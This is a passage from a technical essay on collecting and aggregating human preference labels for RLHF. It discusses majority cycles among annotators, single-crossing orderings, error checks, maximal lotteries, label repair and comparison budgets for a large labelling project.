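| Full majority | none | a, 56 to 45 | b, 60 to 41 | c, 51 to 50 |

Someone running a project sees only the full group's votes, but the argument also works in reverse. If a margin in the full group exceeds k, removing k people can't overturn it. With k = 6, any vote of 54 to 47 or wider has the same winner as in the core, so every cycle must contain a vote of 53 to 48 or closer. If the closest vote in a cycle were 61 to 40, at least 21 of the 101 people would have to be misfits.

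The rule protects most pairs when there are few misfits. If crossing points were spread evenly along the core of 95, six misfits could reverse only about 6% of pairs, or roughly three of the 45. The rule is much less useful for small panels. With two misfits on a panel of five, a pair is safe only if the other three all agree. It can't guarantee any pair in a typical election in Boehmer and Schaar's data, where about 20 of the 30 voters had to be removed, because the remaining ten can't produce a margin above 20. Most of those elections had a clear winner anyway, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that an election will have no clear winner.

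### When the misfit lies in the responses

Sometimes nearly everyone breaks the pattern, but only on responses that are very similar. Dey and Misra show how to recover rankings in this case, assuming the profile has single-crossing width w, meaning that it becomes single-crossing once we merge blocks of at most w responses that stay together in everyone's ranking.

The method picks one response from each block and recovers everyone's ranking of these representatives, using whichever single-crossing method suits the situation. It then sorts each block separately for each annotator. If q(m, n) is the cost of the chosen method for m responses and n annotators, the total is of order

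$$q(m/w,\, n) + mn\log w.$$

The second term soon dominates, because sorting inside the blocks requires questioning every annotator. The worst-case totals for ten responses and 1,000 annotators in a known order are as follows.

| Blocks | Between blocks | Inside blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of one response | 472 | 0 | 472 |
| Five of two | 107 | 5,000 | 5,107 |
| Two of five | 11 | 14,000 | 14,011 |
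| One of ten | 0 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

A vote between responses in different blocks always comes out the same way as the vote between the blocks' representatives, so a majority cycle in an odd group has to stay inside one block. A cycle needs at least three responses, so an odd group with blocks of two always has a majority ranking.

The method takes the blocks as given. A developer might guess that two paraphrases belong together, but if some annotators rank another response between them, the procedure won't detect the error. In their abstract, Dey and Misra also promise methods for profiles that become single-crossing after removing a few voters or candidates, but in the paper they prove a result only for width.

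### Errors that leave no trace

The answers from a binary search on a single pair can't contradict each other, because any sequence of ten answers fits exactly one crossing point. The search also never questions most of the annotators. If a hundred of the unquestioned annotators don't fit the line, the search still assigns them preferences that do.

One check needs no further comparisons. If annotator 1 ranks three responses abc, the crossing point for a and c must lie between the other two crossing points or coincide with one of them. The running example passes, because the preferences switch after A1 for a and b, after A2 for a and c, and after A4 for b and c. If we had mistakenly concluded that nobody switches between a and c, we would have inferred a cycle for A5, who would prefer c to b, b to a, and a to c. Ten responses give 120 triples to check, though passing every check doesn't prove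 that the crossing points are right.

To catch the rest, we have to ask some extra questions. We can pick annotators and pairs at random and compare the answers with the inferred preferences. If people never made mistakes, 59 such checks without a single disagreement would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the inferred preferences are wrong. When people do make mistakes, we also need to repeat some questions to the same people. If each answer is wrong with probability e, two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% disagreement rate points to e = 10%. If a share q of the inferred preferences is wrong, the random checks disagree with them at a rate of

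$$e + q(1 - 2e).$$

A rate of 26% would then mean that q is 20%. The locations of the disagreements also help identify their cause, because a misplaced crossing point causes errors only between the true and estimated positions, while misfits can occur anywhere along the line.

When questions are repeated, people who remember their answers will look more reliable than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest rewording questions and changing the order of presentation, and think that even a small set of repeated items is informative. None of these checks would reveal that two annotators consistently understand "helpful" in different ways, one as informative and the other as comforting. To detect such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

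When the annotator order is unknown, errors are easier to detect but cause more trouble. The list method checks every annotator's ranking, and a 47th distinct ranking of ten responses would show that something is wrong. But with a 10% error rate, an annotator whose ranking is already on the list answers all 15 comparisons correctly only about 21% of the time, so most of the rankings that appear new would be mistakes.

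### Turning a cycle into probabilities

If a cycle survives all these checks, one option is to use a maximal lottery instead of looking for a single best response. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability such that no response, or mix of responses, beats the lottery on average. The Nash learning method of Munos and colleagues trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains the language model until no competitor's answers would win more than half of the comparisons against its own. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the result is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random.

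For a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example with 101 annotators, the margins are 11 for a over b, 19 for b over c, and 1 for c over a. The lottery therefore picks a with probability 19/31 (61%), c with probability 11/31 (35%) and b with probability 1/31 (3%). If one of the 51 people who prefer c to a changed their mind, a would beat both b and c, and its probability would jump from 61% to 100%. Munos and colleagues give a different example, in which the probabilities change smoothly as the population changes.

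The evidence on training language models with cyclic preferences comes from a toy experiment. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with a method that approximates the maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. When they ran the earlier three-and-two example with colours in place of letters, RLHF produced the Borda winner and the lottery method produced the majority's favourite.

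It is also unclear how often real data need this treatment. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both propose preference models that can represent cycles, but they test them on cycles constructed by judging different pairs on different criteria, such as honesty for one and helpfulness for another. These tests show that the models can learn a cycle, but they don't measure how often annotators produce one.

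Training two competing models takes more memory than training one and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model can play against itself instead. It generates several answers, a preference model compares every pair, and each answer's reward is its share of wins. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, not text. Users also get different answers to the same question, which seems fine for a matter of tone but much less so for medical advice.

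### Repairing the labels

If a cycle comes from noise, it makes more sense to fix the labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Voting with the Graph* using AI judges, which produced cycles among four responses in 5% to 9% of cases. Their method orders the responses so that few of the judge's verdicts contradict the order, discards those that do, and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus losses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the model trained this way scored 52.9, compared with 51.6 when they left the cycles alone and 51.0 when they reversed the conflicting verdicts. These gaps are small, since scores varied by about one point between training runs, but the repair adds less than 0.1% to the computing time.

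When three responses form a cycle, each has one win and one loss, so the bad label has to be identified from the margins instead of the win counts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, add up the verdicts of several AI judges and try to break every cycle by removing the set of labels with the least total weight. With three small judges, this step raised the average score of the selected answers on five benchmarks from 54.9 to 56.1. They use a shortcut because finding the best set to remove is NP-complete in general, but for ten responses a computer can find the exact solution by working through the 1,024 subsets of the responses.

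For the 101 annotators, this method would drop the 51 to 50 vote for c over a and return the ranking abc. The margin rule confirms that choice if we know k is 6, because the margins of the other two votes are too wide for six outsiders to have reversed the results. When every vote in a cycle has a wide margin, the annotators probably do split into factions, and removing the weakest label just overrules one of the majorities.

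Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, correct labels on a much larger scale. They keep or discard each pair according to whether its label agrees with reward models and AI judges that learned from human-checked examples, rather than by looking for cycles. Training on 26 million curated pairs gave their best standard model an average score of 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding discarded pairs with the labels reversed raised it to 88.6. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor result for reversal in *Voting with the Graph*. Here separate evidence suggested that the reversed labels had been wrong, whereas a cycle doesn't show which of its labels is wrong.

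The human checking was labor-intensive, with annotators using search engines and other tools. In an early test, human curation improved the reward model by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI judges alone improved it by only 0.1. Liu, Zeng and colleagues didn't verify the reversed labels, and they warn that their annotation rules may miss minority preferences. This kind of filter can't distinguish a label that reflects a real minority view from a mistake.

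### Separate reward models for separate groups

The remaining option is to give each group its own reward model. In the example, the core would get the ranking abc and the six outsiders cab, and the cycle would disappear because their votes would no longer be combined. This suits lasting differences in taste better than deleting labels does, but it has the least supporting evidence. Liu, Zeng and colleagues mention personalised reward models only as future work, and Ghafouri and colleagues caution that developers should first establish that annotators have stable preferences.

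Each extra group also needs its own labels. Under the earlier assumption that every pair splits at least 60 to 40, one large group needs a panel of 95 people and up to 2,090 comparisons per prompt, so two large groups would need up to 4,180. The developer must also work out which group a new user belongs to. A group of six out of 101 may be too small to supply enough labels for its own reward model.

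## How would the query results carry over to a real labelling project?

Companies' current labelling projects would miss most of the savings, because few have the same people judge many of the same prompts. With 15 annotators and 10,000 prompts of four responses each, a project built around the theory could ask only the median annotator and make 50,000 comparisons, instead of the 900,000 needed to ask everyone about every pair. But the project would first have to identify the median annotator, and that person would have to remain the median from one prompt to the next.

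### How projects collect preferences now

| Dataset | Responses shown together | People judging the same item | Annotators in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (2025 release) | 2 | 1 | anyone who votes |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | 227 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 3 to 5 | more than 6,400 |
| Community Alignment | 4 | at least 10, on 2,582 prompts | 3,603 |

Arena, a public website for comparing language models, is furthest from a fixed panel. According to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a user types a prompt, sees answers from two randomly assigned models, and may pick one, declare a tie, reject both or not vote. The release used in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* has 135,634 votes on 53 models, with only one pair observed for each prompt. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), most of the 1.3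 million labels come from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so those labels don't come from individual annotators.

Paid projects often collect several labels per pair, but the annotators change from pair to pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair, kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. They reasoned that such tasks were too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This filtering may well improve a reward model, but it also removes the disagreements that a test for single-crossing would need. MultiPref has four labels per pair, so votes can tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of the four labels at random for training, to imitate typical RLHF data.

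With two responses per prompt, no cycle can occur, so the guarantee about rankings matters only when a prompt has three or more. Community Alignment is the dataset closest to what the theory needs (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Its annotators saw four responses at a time, and each annotator's choices are recorded separately. But they picked only their favourite, which leaves the other three unranked. Half of the annotators made 67 choices or fewer, and at least half of those choices were on prompts they had written themselves.

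Many preference labels now involve no human annotator. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) builds some of its pairs by assuming that a large model's answer is better than a very small model's, and uses a GPT model to judge others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 from longer conversations. Of the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, only about a million came from the stage in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues used human checking. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses human labels to train an AI judge, which compares 16 responses per prompt. Comparing all 120 pairs would take too much compute, so the judge compares each response only with the next one in a circle, which takes 16 comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair instead.

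Companies still pay people for this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers hired through data platforms. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is unknown how the leading laboratories divide the labelling between people and AI. The book puts the price of a human label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at less than a cent.

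AI judges best fit the theory's assumptions about access. In *TaP* (2025), several language models judge every pair of responses to a prompt. The models stay available throughout, and a developer can query them in any order. But 900,000 AI labels would cost less than 9,000 dollars, so using fewer queries would save little money, and a majority of language models may not choose the same responses as a majority of people. Reducing the number of queries therefore matters mainly for human labels.

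### One order for each prompt, or one for all of them?

Annotators compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt, so the majority labels on a prompt form a ranking if the annotators can be ordered so that their preferences on that prompt are single-crossing. The order can differ between prompts. It could follow risk tolerance for the tenant's question about withholding rent, and taste for sentimentality for a wedding speech request.

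To save comparisons, we also need one order that fits every prompt, so that we can learn it on some prompts and reuse it on others. If we had to find the order again for each prompt, we would save nothing, because with four responses the method for an unknown order takes more comparisons than sorting.

That is plausible when a single trade-off causes most of the disagreement. If every prompt in a project is a borderline request and the annotators differ mainly in how much risk they accept, those who are more cautious on one batch of prompts will probably be more cautious on the next.

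A single line-up of annotators is much harder to believe in when the prompts cover mixed topics. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using responses written to express different values. People varied on two dimensions, from traditional to secular and from valuing security to valuing self-expression, and every country had people in all four combinations. Take one person from each combination and two prompts. In the first, someone is grieving, and the responses offer religious or secular comfort. In the second, someone is choosing a job, and the responses recommend the secure option or the fulfilling one. Each prompt has only one pair of responses, so each is single-crossing on its own. But the four people have all four possible combinations of preferences over the two pairs, like the annotators who differed over bluntness and brevity, so no single line-up works for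 both prompts.

The survey probably overstates the spread somewhat. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two dimensions, so their position on each dimension is based on roughly seven choices. Most people were near the middle, and chance alone would put some of them in every corner.

Ordinary datasets could mislead in the other direction. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from 21 language models, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values. Annotators can't show that they disagree about answers they never see, so an order learned on such sets might seem to fit everything, then fail on more varied responses.

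Staffing is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues hired separate pools of annotators for general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. If annotators in different pools never judge the same prompt, their labels can't be used to place them in a single order. A large project would therefore need at least one order per pool, and probably one per topic.

### A budget for 10,000 prompts

Suppose the same 15 annotators stay for the whole project, answer consistently, and fit the same single-crossing order on all 10,000 prompts. The published theorems cover one set of responses at a time, so the budget below applies their query counts to each prompt separately.

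Four responses form six pairs, so having all 15 annotators compare every pair takes 6 × 15 = 90 comparisons per prompt. Sorting four responses takes at most five comparisons, so sorting by panel majority takes at most 5 × 15 = 75. If we know the annotators' order, we can recover every ranking with at most 5 + 24 = 29 comparisons by sorting for the first annotator and then searching for the six pairs' crossing points, at four comparisons each. Sorting for the median annotator alone takes at most five.

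Suppose all 15 annotators judge all six pairs on 100 extra calibration prompts to learn the order, which adds 9,000 comparisons. In principle three prompts might be enough, since each has up to six crossing points and there are 14 gaps between annotators, but people make mistakes. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, and half of the pairs divide the panel at points spread evenly along the line, a rough calculation suggests that 100 prompts would place most annotators within about one position of their correct place.

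| Design | Per prompt | 10,000 prompts | With calibration | Pays after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel, all six pairs | 90 | 900,000 | – | – |
| Sorting by panel majority | 75 | 750,000 | – | – |
| All rankings, known order | 29 | 290,000 | 299,000 | 196 prompts |
| Median annotator only | 5 | 50,000 | 59,000 | 129 prompts |

The last column compares each design with sorting by panel majority. Using the median annotator saves 70 comparisons per prompt, so it takes 129 prompts to make up for the 9,000 comparisons used to find the order. If each topic needs its own order, each topic needs at least that many prompts. With twenty topics of 500 prompts, the median design would take 230,000 comparisons in total, still a large saving. With a hundred topics of 100 prompts, it would take 950,000, more than asking every annotator to make every comparison.

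Sorting by panel majority is a poor choice even without an order. If each annotator sorts the four responses alone, the project still needs at most 750,000 comparisons, but it gets all 15 rankings and nobody has to wait for the result of one vote before starting the next.

At a dollar per comparison, the full panel costs 900,000 dollars and the median design costs 59,000. For scale, Lambert describes a contract of about 500,000 dollars as a smaller one. The median design is much cheaper than the full panel, but hardly anyone pays for a full panel. The cheapest common practice is to collect one label on one pair per prompt, which takes 10,000 comparisons and so costs 10,000 dollars. The median design costs more than that, but it produces a full ranking.

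Time is also a problem. Lambert gives six weeks as a typical contract length, with data arriving in weekly batches. At 40 hours a week, the median annotator would have 86 seconds per prompt. Responses in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 1,700 characters, so four of them run to more than a thousand words, and nobody can read and rank that much in 86 seconds. Using five separate panels of 15, each with its own calibration and median annotator, would allow about seven minutes per prompt but raise the total to 95,000 comparisons. For recovering every ranking, the difficulty is the number of rounds. If the project can send out new questions only once a week, sorting for the first annotator and then running four rounds of searching takes five of the six weeks.

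### What gets lost when one person decides

When labels come from a single annotator, they include that annotator's mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If mistakes are independent, that implies an error rate of 20% per answer, and someone who sorts four responses at that rate would get the whole ranking right only about a third of the time. The sample was only 75 comparisons. The questions were also about how a model should use its memory of the user, and other tasks may well be easier.

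At the same error rate, a majority vote among 15 annotators is wrong 0.4% of the time when they all truly prefer the same option, but 42% of the time when their true preferences split 8 to 7. Asking the median annotator alone is more accurate in the second case, though this advantage may not be real, because the median annotator is probably close to indifferent about such a pair and so more error-prone than usual.

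With one label per pair, the project also loses its record of disagreement, so a developer can't tell which comparisons had high or low agreement. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons with different levels of agreement. The most accurate model came from the set with a range of agreement levels, and the least accurate from the set with the lowest agreement. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) requires the share of annotators who prefer each response, so it also requires at least two labels per pair. Recovering all rankings with a known order does produce these shares, but most of them are inferred using the single-crossing assumption rather than collected from annotators.

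Nor can the median design reveal that the assumption is wrong, since one consistent person's answers always form a ranking.

A project must also decide whether one person's ranking should stand for everyone's. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and decides each pair only from people's views on that pair, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences prevail whatever the others want. The theorem does not apply to majority voting here because single-crossing excludes most sets of rankings. The median annotator is not a dictator while everyone votes, since who stands in the middle depends on all of them. But once a project picks that person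 and stops asking the rest, that person becomes a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the labels stay the same even if the others change their minds.

An annotator who knew the plan could give moderate answers during calibration to be chosen, and then label according to more extreme views. The middle of a hired panel may also be far from the middle of the public. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow or opaque choice of respondents risks amplifying bias. Conitzer and colleagues argue that input from a wider range of people makes it less likely that something important is missed and makes people readier to accept the resulting system. 10,000 rankings by one contractor seem unlikely to have those benefits, even if they provably match the panel's majority.

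### What to keep if the assumption is only roughly true

A project could modify the median design slightly by asking the middle three annotators. Under single-crossing, their majority ranking is the same as the median annotator's, so the target doesn't change. This takes 159,000 comparisons, including calibration. When all three have the same true preference and each answer is wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time.

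A project can also skip calibration and draw a small panel at random for each prompt. The table shows how often such a panel's majority would differ from the majority of all 15 annotators on a pair they disagree about, assuming single-crossing preferences, no mistakes, and crossing points spread evenly along the line.

| Who judges each prompt | Comparisons | Disputed pairs decided differently |
|---|---|---|
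| One random annotator | 50,000 | 27% |
| Three random annotators | 150,000 | 18% |
| Five random annotators | 250,000 | 14% |
| Middle three, after calibration | 159,000 | 0% |

Knowing the order therefore helps, but the random panels don't need a shared order, and the disagreements fall mostly on close votes. If the same panel, with an odd number of people, judges every pair for a given prompt, any cycle in the labels reflects a real conflict within the panel, not differences in who judged which pair.

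Storing an annotator code with every label takes almost no effort, and much of the analysis is impossible without it. According to Zhang and colleagues, HH, an early Anthropic dataset with 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, doesn't separate its labels by annotator, so it can't be used to check whether one order of those people fits every prompt. Community Alignment would allow a partial check. If one order fits every prompt, then among the people who judged a given prompt, those with the same favourite must be next to each other, because anyone between two people who rank a response first must also rank it first. The groups on one prompt should therefore fit the same order as the groups on another, which can be checked if enough of the same people judged both.

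For the same reason, a project should keep the labels it filters out. Removing outliers before training is reasonable, but a project that deletes them can't find out later whether the annotators who gave those labels were careless or consistently wanted something else.

A project could combine these choices by giving 9,500 prompts to random panels of three and having all 15 annotators judge every pair on the other 500. That takes 142,500 + 45,000 = 187,500 comparisons, a quarter of what sorting every prompt by the full panel's majority would take. If the full panel's votes form a cycle on about 10% of prompts, a random sample of 500 would estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. The project could also use those 500 prompts to check whether one order of the annotators holds across topics. If it does, later batches could go to the middle three annotators. The labels already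 collected are still usable if it doesn't.
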